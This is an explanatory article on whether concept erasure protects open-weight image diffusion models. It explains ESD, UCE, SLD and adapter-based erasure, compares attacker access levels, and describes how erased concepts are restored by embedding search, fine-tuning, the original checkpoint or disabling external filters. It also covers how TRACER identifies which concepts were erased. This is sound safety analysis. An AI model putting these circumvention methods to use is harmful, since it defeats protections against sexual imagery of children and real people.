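# Does concept erasure protect open-weight image models?

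## Open-weight image models and how a concept is erased from them

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator, or the way it runs, so that it stops producing a chosen subject, such as nudity, a living painter's style, or a real person's face. Developers use it because these generators learned from billions of web images, and retraining one on filtered images is expensive and only partly effective. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. In the paper's tests, 417 of the 4,703 images that the model made from a standard set of prompts still showed exposed body parts.

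An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. If a developer erases nudity from such a model and publishes the files, anyone who downloads them can alter any part of the model and try to restore what was erased. Black Forest Labs (2026), the company behind the FLUX image models, releases open-weight models and describes several rounds of fine-tuning that suppress certain concepts to help prevent sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of real people. Gandikota and colleagues (2023) wrote that because their method edits the weights themselves, it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". To judge that claim, one needs to know how a model turns a sentence into a picture and what the edit changes.

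### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, generates images from prompts such as "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh". Its public repository, *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, published by the research group CompVis, has separate folders for a tokenizer, a text encoder, a denoiser, an autoencoder, a scheduler and a safety checker.

The tokenizer cuts the sentence into word pieces and gives each a number. The text encoder, a network called CLIP, turns these numbers into vectors called the text embedding. The denoiser starts from random noise in a latent, a compressed grid with an eighth of the picture's height and width, which saves computation. At each step, the denoiser uses the current latent and the text embedding to predict the noise in the latent, and the scheduler computes how much of that noise to subtract. After perhaps fifty steps, the decoder, one half of the autoencoder,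 expands the clean latent into a full-size picture. The safety checker replaces the picture with a black image if it detects sexual content.

The text encoder, denoiser, autoencoder and safety checker consist of weights, which are files of learned numbers that a program must load to use. The scheduler is code with a settings file. Code also sets the order of the stages and sends the picture to the safety checker. The checker is a separate file, listed by CompVis at 1.22 gigabytes, and the denoiser produces the same latent whether or not a program loads the checker. A developer who wants the protection to stay with the denoiser when it is copied must therefore build it into the denoiser's weights.

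A prompt influences the picture through the denoiser's cross-attention layers. Each layer has two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which multiply a word's embedding $c$ to give a key $k = W_k c$ and a value $v = W_v c$. The layer compares the keys with a query computed from each region of the unfinished picture, and where a key matches, it mixes the corresponding value into that region. The key for "Van Gogh" therefore determines where the name takes effect, and the value determines what it adds. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes cross-attention as the mechanism that gives text tokens their visual meaning, which makes it an obvious place to edit when erasing a concept.

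The program that runs the model also strengthens the prompt's influence, by a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. They trained one network both with and without its condition (here, the prompt), dropping the condition at random during training, so that the same weights can yield two predictions. During generation the program computes both at every step and combines them:

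$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\text{empty}}+\alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

Each $\epsilon$ is a prediction of the noise in the same latent at the same step. The denoiser computes $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$ with the user's text embedding and $\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ with an empty prompt, and the scheduler receives the combined prediction $\hat{\epsilon}$. The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ multiplies it. At $\alpha=1$ the formula returns the plain prompted prediction. Larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect and reduce variety somewhat. The user sets the scale when running the program, and it is not stored in the weight files.

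### Fine-tuning and LoRA

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and interventions during generation that leave the weights unchanged. In fine-tuning, the developer chooses a new objective and trains the model further, adjusting its existing weights in small steps until its predictions fit that objective. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

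Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised a cheaper form for language models, low-rank adaptation, which users of image models have since taken up. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

When $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ and $k$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and $r=4$, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. $A$ and $B$ form an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can be stored in a separate file from the original weights.

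A developer can also merge the adapter by computing $W+BA$ once and storing the sum. Anyone who holds $B$ and $A$ can undo this by subtracting $BA$, as Hu and colleagues point out, but someone who receives only the sum has a single table of numbers that doesn't show what the adapter added. Some erasure methods consist of an adapter, merged or not. The same fine-tuning procedure that moves weights away from a concept can also move them back towards it.

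### Two ways of editing the weights

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, is a form of fine-tuning. Write $\theta^*$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones. Gandikota and colleagues want a model in which the probability of an image $x$ obeys

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

An image becomes rarer the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the severity. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c\,|\,x)$ with a ratio of $P(x\,|\,c)$ to $P(x)$. The gradient of the logarithm then becomes a statement about noise, because a denoiser's noise prediction corresponds, up to scale, to the gradient of a log probability. The result is the training target:

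$$\epsilon^{\text{new}}_{c}\;\longrightarrow\;\epsilon^{\text{old}}_{\text{empty}}-\eta\,(\epsilon^{\text{old}}_{c}-\epsilon^{\text{old}}_{\text{empty}})$$

The labels "old" and "new" mark predictions by the original weights $\theta^*$ and the edited weights $\theta$, and the subscript $c$ means that the prompt names the concept. The right-hand side is the guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$. Training needs no pictures of the concept. The copy being trained produces a partly denoised latent from the prompt $c$. A frozen copy of the original predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with $c$ and once without. The program combines these two predictions into the target on the right, then adjusts the copy being trained to reduce the squared distance between its prediction with $c$ and the target.

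Guidance amplifies this effect when someone runs the edited model. If training leaves the unprompted prediction unchanged, the prompted prediction now differs from it by $-\eta$ times the concept's direction, and a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies that difference to $-7.5\eta$. Including the erased name in the prompt therefore pushes the image away from the style, which explains why the method works so well on the prompt it was built for. The objective is narrow, however, because the loss contains only one text condition, $c$, and no term that measures whether the denoiser could still draw the subject from some other input. *CRCE* (2025) makes a related criticism of ESD, that it takes no account of concepts related to the target or of unrelated ones that deserve protection.

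How far the effect spreads beyond $c$ depends on which weights are tuned. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, and the erasure acts mainly when the artist's name is in the prompt. ESD-u tunes all the other layers of the denoiser. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for nudity, which the original model often produces from prompts that never mention it. But when the target was Van Gogh, ESD-u also removed features from other painters' styles. Raising $\eta$ strengthens the erasure but also does more damage to other concepts. At $\eta=1$, ESD-u removed 83 percent of nudity detections and lowered recognition of unrelated objects by 7 percent; at $\eta=10$, the figures were 92 and 34 percent.

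Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training at all. Gandikota and colleagues leave the denoiser alone except for the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ in cross-attention, and compute replacements for these directly. The editor draws up a list $E$ of concepts to change and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve, and for each old matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ looks for the $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-v_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

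The target $v_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for a substitute concept. For a painter the substitute might be the word "art"; for nudity it is the empty prompt. The second sum penalises any change in the output for the preserved concepts. Since $W$ enters the expression only through squares of linear terms, setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum in one calculation. Let the columns of a matrix $C_E$ be the embeddings of the concepts to change, the columns of $V$ their targets, and the columns of $C_P$ the embeddings to preserve, with a raised $T$ for the transpose. Then

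$$W=\big(VC_E^{T}+W^{\text{old}}C_PC_P^{T}\big)\big(C_EC_E^{T}+C_PC_P^{T}\big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) therefore presents the UCE loss with a third term, which guarantees that the inverse exists and helps with preservation. Applying the edit takes less than a minute, and one calculation can cover many concepts. Image quality and agreement with the prompt stayed close to the original model's when 100 artists were erased, but with 500 erased, the CLIP score, which measures that agreement, fell from 31.3 to 21.1.

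UCE doesn't directly specify the output for prompts on neither list. Because the edit is linear, the keys and values for any other word shift according to how much its embedding overlaps with the edited ones, and barely change if the overlap is small. UCE changes only the key and value matrices, so although the name "Van Gogh" now produces generic art, the layers that turned the old keys and values into swirling brushwork are still in the denoiser.

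### Measuring success

To test object erasure, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten classes one at a time, including churches, parachutes and French horns, generated 500 images of each, and ran the image classifier ResNet-50 on them. The classifier recognised the named object in 78.2 percent of the original model's images and in 12.6 percent after erasure with ESD-u. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Churches were still recognised in 54.2 percent of images, the highest rate of the ten, because the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings. On the same test, Gandikota and colleagues report that UCE reduced recognition of the erased classes to 2.6 percent, with no loss of accuracy on the others.

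Style is harder to score. In the ESD study, 13 people rated, from one to five, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five genuine works. Imitations by the original model averaged 3.21, and images from ESD-x averaged 1.12. For faces, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) used an automatic celebrity detector.

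The usual test for nudity is the I2P benchmark, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, though many contain no explicit words. A detector called NudeNet then counts exposed body parts. In the ESD paper, the original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts and the ESD-u model produced 134, a reduction of 83 percent. The UCE paper used the same prompts and detector but reports a reduction of 64 percent for ESD-u, and 49 percent for UCE. Scores for erasing objects also vary. Pham and colleagues ran ESD's public training scripts on the same ten classes, with slightly different prompt wording, and measured 0.2 percent where the ESD paper reported 12.6. Gaps this large make it unsafe to rank methods by percentages from different papers. Detectors also make mistakes, and the ESD paper reports that NudeNet gives too many false positives for male genitalia.

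Studies that try to defeat an erasure report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a detector finds the erased concept in the output. This rate depends on what counts as finding the concept. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict rate for nudity, which counts only NudeNet's five explicit categories, and a permissive one. For painters, it counts an attempt as successful when the artist is among the top three guesses of a style classifier with 129 classes. The success rate also depends on how often the erased model produces the concept before any attack. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this starting rate, by the strict nudity measure, was 0.7 percent for a model erased with ESD and 23.9 percent for one erased with a pruning method. An attack that reached 25 percent would have raised the rate by about 24 percentage points in the first case and about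 1 in the second.

A low score on ordinary prompts shows that a concept has been suppressed, meaning that it no longer appears when people type normal requests. Removal is a much stronger property, because it would mean that the model is no better at producing or learning the concept than a model that never learned it. Neither ResNet-50 nor NudeNet can show this from the outputs of ordinary prompts. Pham and colleagues objected that developers had tested their erased models only on the original wording and close variants of it, and suspected that the methods acted as a kind of input filter. They then recovered erased concepts without changing any weights. Some developers test more rigorously than the early papers did. The model card on NVIDIA's *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev* page describes outside evaluations of 21 checkpoints of two FLUX models, in which testers used adversarial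 prompts to try to elicit sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate imagery. Adversarial prompts still test the model only through its inputs, while anyone who downloads it also has access to the weights.

### The models behind the evidence

ESD, UCE and the seven methods that Pham and colleagues examined were all tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which still appears in recent work. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) uses ESD as a baseline and describes it as a method for version 1.4. In 2026, Tae and colleagues ran half of their experiments on version 1.4 and the other half on FLUX.1-dev. Using the same model lets researchers compare new results with old ones, but version 1.4 is much smaller than the newest models. Its denoiser has about 860 million parameters, while FLUX.2 dev, which Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, has 32 billion.

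FLUX differs from older models in design as well as size. It replaces their denoiser network, a U-Net, with a transformer. It also predicts a velocity, the direction and rate at which the latent should move between noise and picture, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts the noise itself. ESD has been adapted to such models in a baseline described in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), which combines an ESD loss for velocities with a term that reduces attention to the concept's words. UCE needs linear cross-attention projections and, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), works on any architecture that has them.

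Tae and colleagues applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev, writing their own ports where a method did not support one of the models. Before any attack, the average strict nudity rate was similar, 8.6 percent on Stable Diffusion and 7.6 percent on FLUX, but the methods ranked differently. A pruning method left the most nudity on Stable Diffusion. On FLUX it left about half as much as Ablating Concepts, which performed worst there but had ranked in the middle on Stable Diffusion. Some of the change in ranking may come from the ports, but the change is still a reason to treat a method's record on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as weak evidence about the models people download now.

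## What an attacker with the weights can do

Someone who downloads an erased model can read its weights, change the code that runs it and train it further. Each of these abilities defeats some safeguards but not others. Researchers who test erasure make very different assumptions about which abilities the attacker has, so a reported result means little unless the reader knows what was assumed.

### Five levels of access

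With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like any customer of a hosted service. The attacker can reword a request or try thousands of variants, but every request goes through the operator's safeguards, which may include a prompt filter, erased weights, a check on the finished image and a log of who asked for what. These safeguards all stay in place, so a successful attack has to get past every one.

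An attacker who can read the weights has less need to guess. For any input, they can compute how a small change in each of its numbers would alter the denoiser's prediction, and follow these gradients towards an input that brings the concept back. Pham and colleagues used Textual Inversion, which searches for a new embedding that may not match any word. A filter that looks for forbidden words cannot block an input that contains none. Fixed-weight white-box access assumes that the attacker leaves the weights unchanged, so the erasure edit stays in place and affects how hard the search is.

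Someone who runs the model on their own computer controls the code, so they can leave out the prompt filter, the safety checker or a separate adapter, change the guidance scale, or pass an embedding straight to the denoiser. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes external filters as trivial for such a user to disable, so only safeguards in the weights still apply.

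Researchers sometimes test a defence without considering that an attacker with the weights chooses what code to run. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a module that finds the part of an unfinished picture where an erased object is forming and overwrites it with noise. Against an attacker with white-box access, the module cut the object's rate of reappearance by at least 40 percentage points. But the module is code that runs alongside the model, and an attacker with the weights on their own machine would not run it. The result applies to a service whose operator runs the module while the attacker studies a copy of the weights elsewhere.

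An attacker who can change the weights as well as the code has full white-box access. Starting from the erased weights, they can fine-tune the denoiser on pictures of the concept or train an adapter. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Safeguards in the weights therefore can't rule out misuse, but they can increase the time, skill and money it takes. Laws and licence terms still apply to the attacker.

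Finally, the attacker may have the original checkpoint, the weights from before erasure. They can run it and ignore the erased copy. They can also attack the erased copy by generating example pictures with the original, retraining the copy to match it, or comparing the two to see what the edit changed. An attacker may have the original whatever other access they have. Even a customer who can only send prompts to the erased model may have the original on their own disk.

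### What the attack studies assume

Pham and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights and components of the erased model, knows the erasure method, can find example images with a search engine, and has a moderate amount of computing power. They rule out modifying the weights, because fine-tuning on enough example images would be a "trivial" way to undo the erasure.

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) presents TRuST, an erasure method that repeatedly identifies the parameters most responsible for a concept and tunes only those. The paper tests TRuST against two attackers. The static attacker knows nothing about the model and prepares prompts in advance, so it can do less than a paying customer, who sees each picture and can adjust the next request. The adaptive attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the erasure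 procedure, but acts only through prompts.

Mansi and colleagues cite deliberate open-sourcing, breaches and insiders among their reasons for expecting an adaptive attacker. In each case, the attacker would probably have a copy of the weights and could retrain the model. They tested this separately, and a short, bounded run of fine-tuning brought back almost nothing that had been erased. Their main comparison with other methods covers only prompts.

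Weng and colleagues test erased models with text, learned embeddings and inverted latents, which are starting noise computed backwards from an existing picture. Their white-box attacker computes the embeddings and latents on the erased model itself. They call white-box access "rarely realistic" and add a black-box attacker, who computes them on a standard, unerased model of the same design and then uses them on the erased one. When the attackers used learned embeddings on a model erased with ESD, a detector found the erased object in 91.1 percent of the white-box attacker's images and 41.2 percent of the black-box attacker's.

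Their judgement about realism is wrong for an open-weight model, because everyone who downloads the file has white-box access. It is more reasonable for a hosted service, but their black-box attacker must insert an embedding or a latent into the erased model, which a service that accepts only text doesn't allow. The closest real case is a service that lets customers upload their own embeddings or pictures.

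Tae and colleagues give the attacker the most access. Their attacker has the erased weights, can update them, and also has the public original model. This attacker doesn't need to know how the developer erased the concept, and doesn't need to collect pictures of it because the original model can generate them. They state that the attack uses the original as well as the erased model, and that it applies to erased versions of models whose originals are still available.

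| Attacker | Reads the erased weights | Changes them | Uses an unerased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Yes | No | Not assumed |
| Mansi and colleagues, adaptive | Yes | No | In one of two attacks |
| Weng and colleagues, white-box | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Weng and colleagues, black-box | No | No | Yes |
| Tae and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The fixed-weight assumption

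Training a denoiser means lowering its average error when it predicts the noise in pictures. Write $z_t$ for a picture's latent after $t$ steps of added noise, $\epsilon$ for that noise, $e$ for the text embedding and $\theta$ for the weights. The error is then

$$L(e,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,e,t)\|^2$$

Textual Inversion lowers the loss $L$ by adjusting the embedding $e$ while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts $\theta$ and keeps $e$ fixed. Both use the same pictures and the same formula, so anyone who can run Textual Inversion has most of what they need for fine-tuning, though fine-tuning a large model takes more memory. Researchers therefore choose to assume that the weights stay fixed, but nothing in a downloaded file stops an attacker from changing them.

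The rule helps show what a model retains. If the weights cannot change and the new input is small, most of the visual detail in a recovered picture must come from the weights. Pham and colleagues tested this reasoning twice. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, they compared concepts well represented in the training data with concepts probably absent from it. They also trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one with a digit left out. In both experiments, Textual Inversion worked significantly worse for what the model had not learned. Its success on an erased model is therefore good evidence that the developer suppressed the concept without removing it.

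This evidence weakens as the input grows, because a larger input can carry more of the picture itself. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a single word embedding holds 768 numbers, while the starting latent for a standard picture holds 16,384. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an inverted latent carries information about the concept. If someone computes a latent from a picture of an aeroplane and the model generates an aeroplane from it, some of that aeroplane may have come from the latent. This still shows that the erasure failed to block the picture, but it reveals less about what the weights contain.

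A model may withstand attacks that leave its weights unchanged and still relearn the concept easily, since training can produce behaviour that no prompt elicits. Training can also be faster than prompt-based attacks. Tae and colleagues report that their weight update took about 2.4 minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 5 minutes on FLUX.1-dev, using one data-centre graphics processor, and that a single update served every later prompt for that concept. The prompt-based attacks in their comparison took up to about 52 minutes for each prompt. Their weight update used the original model from before the erasure, so its times don't show how long retraining takes without that model. Where the original is public, though, assuming that attackers can't change the weights excludes an attack that is both faster and more powerful.

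A high success rate for attacks that leave the weights fixed is a serious finding about an open-weight release, because a real attacker can do at least as much. A low rate is weaker evidence, since it shows only that particular searches over inputs rarely worked. It doesn't show what the model would do after further training.

The assumption does hold in one situation, when a service runs an erased model that anyone can also download. An attacker can study the downloaded copy, find a prompt that defeats the erasure, and send it to the service, whose weights they cannot change. The adaptive attacker that Mansi and colleagues describe fits this case well.

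### Three kinds of release

How much an erasure protects depends on what else the attacker can get. Someone who wants pictures of an erased concept will take the cheapest route, so the cost they face is roughly

$$C=\min(C_{\text{restore}},\;C_{\text{original}},\;C_{\text{other}})$$

$C_{\text{restore}}$ is the cost of restoring the concept in the erased copy, $C_{\text{original}}$ is the cost of obtaining the unerased weights, and $C_{\text{other}}$ is the cost of using a different model that can produce the concept. Better erasure raises only $C_{\text{restore}}$.

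If an erased model is an edited version of one that is already public, an attacker can download the original, which is a few gigabytes. This is true of every ESD or UCE version of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Even an irreversible edit would therefore not hinder a determined attacker. Withdrawing the original would not fix this because, as Casper and colleagues point out, there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

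An erased copy can still be useful to people who choose it, such as a school or a company that doesn't want its product's image generator to produce nudity by accident. It may also have improvements that the original lacks, which would give an attacker a reason to restore it rather than use the original. On FLUX.1-dev, the models that Tae and colleagues retrained even showed explicit nudity more often, on average, than the original did. But an attacker who wants more than the original offers could also train the original, so the erasure still wouldn't stop them.

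If the developer erases the concept before the model's first release and keeps the original private, $C_{\text{original}}$ becomes the effort of obtaining the original through a theft or a leak, and making restoration harder can raise the minimum. The fine-tuning that Black Forest Labs describes would be an example if the company did it before release and kept the earlier weights private. An attacker without the original could not use the method of Tae and colleagues as published, because it requires the original's predictions at every stage. They would have to gather pictures and train on those, as Mansi and colleagues did in their bounded test.

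The evidence for this case is thin. Mansi and colleagues limited the training in advance, so their result doesn't show how much a patient attacker would recover. All four groups also worked with erased copies of models whose originals anyone can download, so their studies largely don't measure how much protection a developer gains by withholding the original. That protection is also limited because the developer can't stop an attacker from switching to any other company's model that already produces the concept.

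With a hosted model, the weights stay on the operator's machines. An attacker can only send prompts and perhaps upload pictures, while the operator can check customers' identities, watch for misuse and fix mistakes. Casper and colleagues illustrate the last point with two language models. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Downloaded image models are just as hard to recall.

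Hosting a model protects the operator's own service. But if that service runs an erased version of a public model, a customer it refuses can download the original, so getting around the erasure again takes no more than a download.

### Working out what the developer erased

A person with both the original and the edited weights can also find out which concepts the developer erased. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, do this with a method called TRACER, which uses both sets of weights and a list of candidate words assumed to include the erased concepts. The attacker doesn't need to know how many concepts the developer erased or by what method.

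TRACER subtracts the original weight matrix $W$ from the edited one $W'$ to get $\Delta W=W'-W$. If $x$ is a vector that enters the matrix, $\Delta W x$ is the change that the edit makes to the output. The squared length of this change is

$$\|\Delta W x\|^2=x^{T}\,(\Delta W^{T}\Delta W)\,x$$

For a UCE edit that targets Van Gogh, this number is large for the painter's name and small for "bicycle" and most other words. The matrix in brackets has the same dimensions for every layer that takes the same kind of input, so TRACER can rescale these matrices and add them across layers to get a single footprint $G$ of the whole edit.

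To test a candidate word, the program puts it into neutral phrases such as "a photo of a church", computes the resulting vector, and reduces the part that it shares with most other words. It then looks for the candidates that together account for the footprint. The share that a set $S$ of candidates covers is

$$\phi(S)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

where $P_S$ projects onto the space that their vectors span, and $\mathrm{tr}$, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal. The program selects the best candidate, then the one that best explains what is left, and so on. Once it has found the erased concepts, the remaining candidates usually look much alike, and this drop in contrast provides an estimate of how many there were. The whole search takes seconds and generates no images.

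Deng and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it named every erased concept and nothing else. The erased concepts were everyday object classes, and the standard test searched a list of 1,000 object names. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER was right every time for ten of the twelve erasure methods, for every number of erased concepts tested. Its lowest scores were 94 percent, for ESD with five erased concepts and for a pruning method with ten. Three of the ten methods had been designed to withstand adversarial prompts or relearning, so making an erasure more robust does not by itself hide its target. Comparing pictures from the two models was far less reliable. When ESD had erased five concepts, this approach found only 16.2 percent of the targets, even when given the correct number of concepts, while TRACER found them all.

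Deng and colleagues motivate their work with a case that is worrying for privacy, in which a provider erases a few people's identities from a model. The original model may be able to depict these people, but it can also depict thousands of others, so an attacker can't tell from it alone whom the provider erased. Comparing the two models' weights could reveal who they are, and some of them may have asked for protection because someone had already abused their image. The comparison would reveal names and no new pictures, but an abuser would learn whom to target and could still use the original model.

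Deng and colleagues have not shown that this works for people. The tests they list cover objects, explicit content and artists' styles. The attacker can find a private person's name only if it is on their list of candidates. An extension of TRACER can build phrases of up to three words, but only from words that the tokenizer keeps whole, which leaves out many unusual surnames. But an attacker who already suspects certain people could add their names to the list, and the calculation is the same for a name as for any other phrase. If the method is as accurate for names as for objects, publishing an erased copy of a public model could leave a private person worse off than publishing nothing. Keeping either set of weights private would prevent an attacker from comparing them.

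### Four kinds of user

Most people who download a model never attack it, and how much protection concept erasure gives depends on who is using the model.

An ordinary user installs the program without modifying it and describes the picture they want. They have full white-box access but don't use it. For this user, suppression is most of what matters because it keeps nudity from appearing when they didn't ask for it, and benchmarks built from ordinary prompts reflect their experience fairly well.

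A curious user rewords prompts, changes settings and perhaps switches off the safety checker, but doesn't train anything. An edit to the weights resists this user better than an external filter does, because getting past the edit takes either a technical search or a file that someone else has prepared.

A determined individual wants to make a particular picture and will learn whatever that requires. If the original model, from before the erasure, is public, they need very little skill because they only have to find and run it. If the developer has kept it private, they must collect pictures, rent or buy a graphics processor and retrain the erased model, and some will give up.

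Someone who modifies models for others may be no more skilled than a determined user working alone, but only has to do the work once for many people. If restoring a concept takes effort $C_{\text{restore}}$ and $n$ people use the result, the effort per person is $C_{\text{restore}}/n$ plus the effort of downloading it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Once a restored copy is in circulation, a curious user can download what only a determined user would otherwise have worked to restore, so an estimate of friction based on the effort of retraining no longer applies to them.

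## Safeguards outside the weights: filters, guidance and adapters

Some safeguards leave the denoiser's weights unchanged and act through separate code or extra parameters loaded alongside them. A user who leaves these parts out may bring a concept back without training.

### Checking the finished picture

Of these safeguards, the Stable Diffusion safety checker is the most separate from the image model. It converts the finished picture into a CLIP embedding and compares this with stored embeddings of unwanted content. If any comparison passes its threshold, the program blocks the picture. The checker ignores the prompt, but *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) showed that prompt wording alone can still get a nude past it, because the words also shape the rest of the picture and so change its embedding.

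The checker also covers only sexual content, as *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes, so it does not filter out a painter's style or a politician's face. The paper adds that specialised detectors need repeated rounds of data collection, cleaning and labelling. A user who removes the checker has the original denoiser, with every concept intact.

### Steering the denoiser's prediction

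A negative prompt acts earlier, at every denoising step. Ordinary guidance compares the prediction for the user's prompt with the prediction for an empty one. A negative prompt puts a description of unwanted content in place of the empty prompt:

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\text{neg}}+\alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

At any guidance scale $\alpha$ above 1, the result moves away from what the negative prompt describes. At $\alpha=1$ the negative terms cancel, so the safeguard has no effect.

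Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a method that Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023, keeps the empty prompt and subtracts a further difference. In simplified form,

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\text{empty}}+\alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}})-\beta\,(\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the prediction for a text that describes unsafe content, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\beta$ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary guidance, and the program generates the same output as it would without SLD.

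ESD uses almost the same difference as a training target, so that the edited weights produce the shifted prediction. SLD instead recomputes the difference at each step, using weights that can still predict unsafe content. Lyu and colleagues say SLD relies on the pretrained model's inappropriate knowledge. If a developer had truly removed the concept from the denoiser, SLD would have nothing to subtract.

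On ordinary prompts, SLD works nearly as well as editing the weights. In *Receler*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) compared several methods on the I2P nudity test. The original model produced 743 detections, SLD 211, UCE 179 and ESD 139. SLD also needs no training, and Lyu and colleagues found that it adds only about a tenth to the time each picture takes. This kind of benchmark doesn't measure the difference that matters most for an open-weight release, which is that a user who runs different code loses SLD's correction but keeps ESD's edit, because that edit is stored in the model file.

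### Gates on the prompt embedding

A program can also change the text embedding before the denoiser receives it. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, do this by subtraction. They take the embedding of the concept's name, subtract the embedding of an empty prompt, and treat the difference $d$ as the direction of the concept. For a prompt with embedding $e$, the program computes

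$$e'=e-\rho\,d$$

and gives the denoiser $e'$ in place of $e$. The number $\rho$ is a gate. It depends on the cosine of the angle between $e$ and $d$, which a sigmoid function turns into a score between 0 and 1. A request for a picture of a harbour should score near zero on nudity and pass through almost unchanged, while an explicit request should score near one and lose the whole of $d$.

Erasing several concepts at once takes more care because their directions overlap. The directions for gulls and sparrows share most of their bird features, so subtracting both would damage every other bird in the prompt. Xiong and colleagues instead embed the names of all detected concepts as a single phrase and subtract the result once.

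The gate works only if the cosine separates prompts that contain the concept from prompts that don't. *DSS* (2026) reports that text embeddings react strongly to sensitive words themselves, so a gate can open even when the picture would have been harmless. Its method therefore takes its signal from the denoiser's middle cross-attention layers, where the text and the unfinished picture interact. The method in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cleans the embedding, runs the denoiser once to find the regions that still respond to the erased concept, and then runs it again with less attention to the concept in those regions.

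Xiong and colleagues found that subtracting a concept from the prompt embedding isn't always enough. Their method doesn't alter the denoiser, which sometimes produces the concept even from a cleaned embedding, an effect they call latent concept persistence. For safety-critical cases, they add an optional loop in which a vision detector checks the image and, if it finds the concept, the program generates again with a stronger subtraction.

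Xiong and colleagues report that, with the method running, only one instance of explicit content remained in their tests and image quality was good. They also claim robustness, but a prompt attack tests the denoiser and the subtraction together. Even a zero percent success rate for an attacker who could read every weight would hold only while the subtraction ran, because a user whose program passes $e$ straight to the denoiser has the original model.

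### Adapters beside the weights

An adapter is more closely attached, because it sits inside the denoiser's layers. Many erasers of this type fit, at least approximately, the formula

$$y=Wx+g(x)\,BAx$$

The input $x$ enters a layer whose original matrix is $W$. As in LoRA, $W$ stays frozen and $BA$ is a low-rank correction. The gate $g(x)$ is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much of the correction to apply. If the program doesn't load the adapter, the layer returns $y=Wx$, exactly as it did before the erasure. The same is true of every other layer with an adapter, so the whole denoiser goes back to its original behaviour without training or example pictures.

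A small case shows the arithmetic. Let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad BA=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

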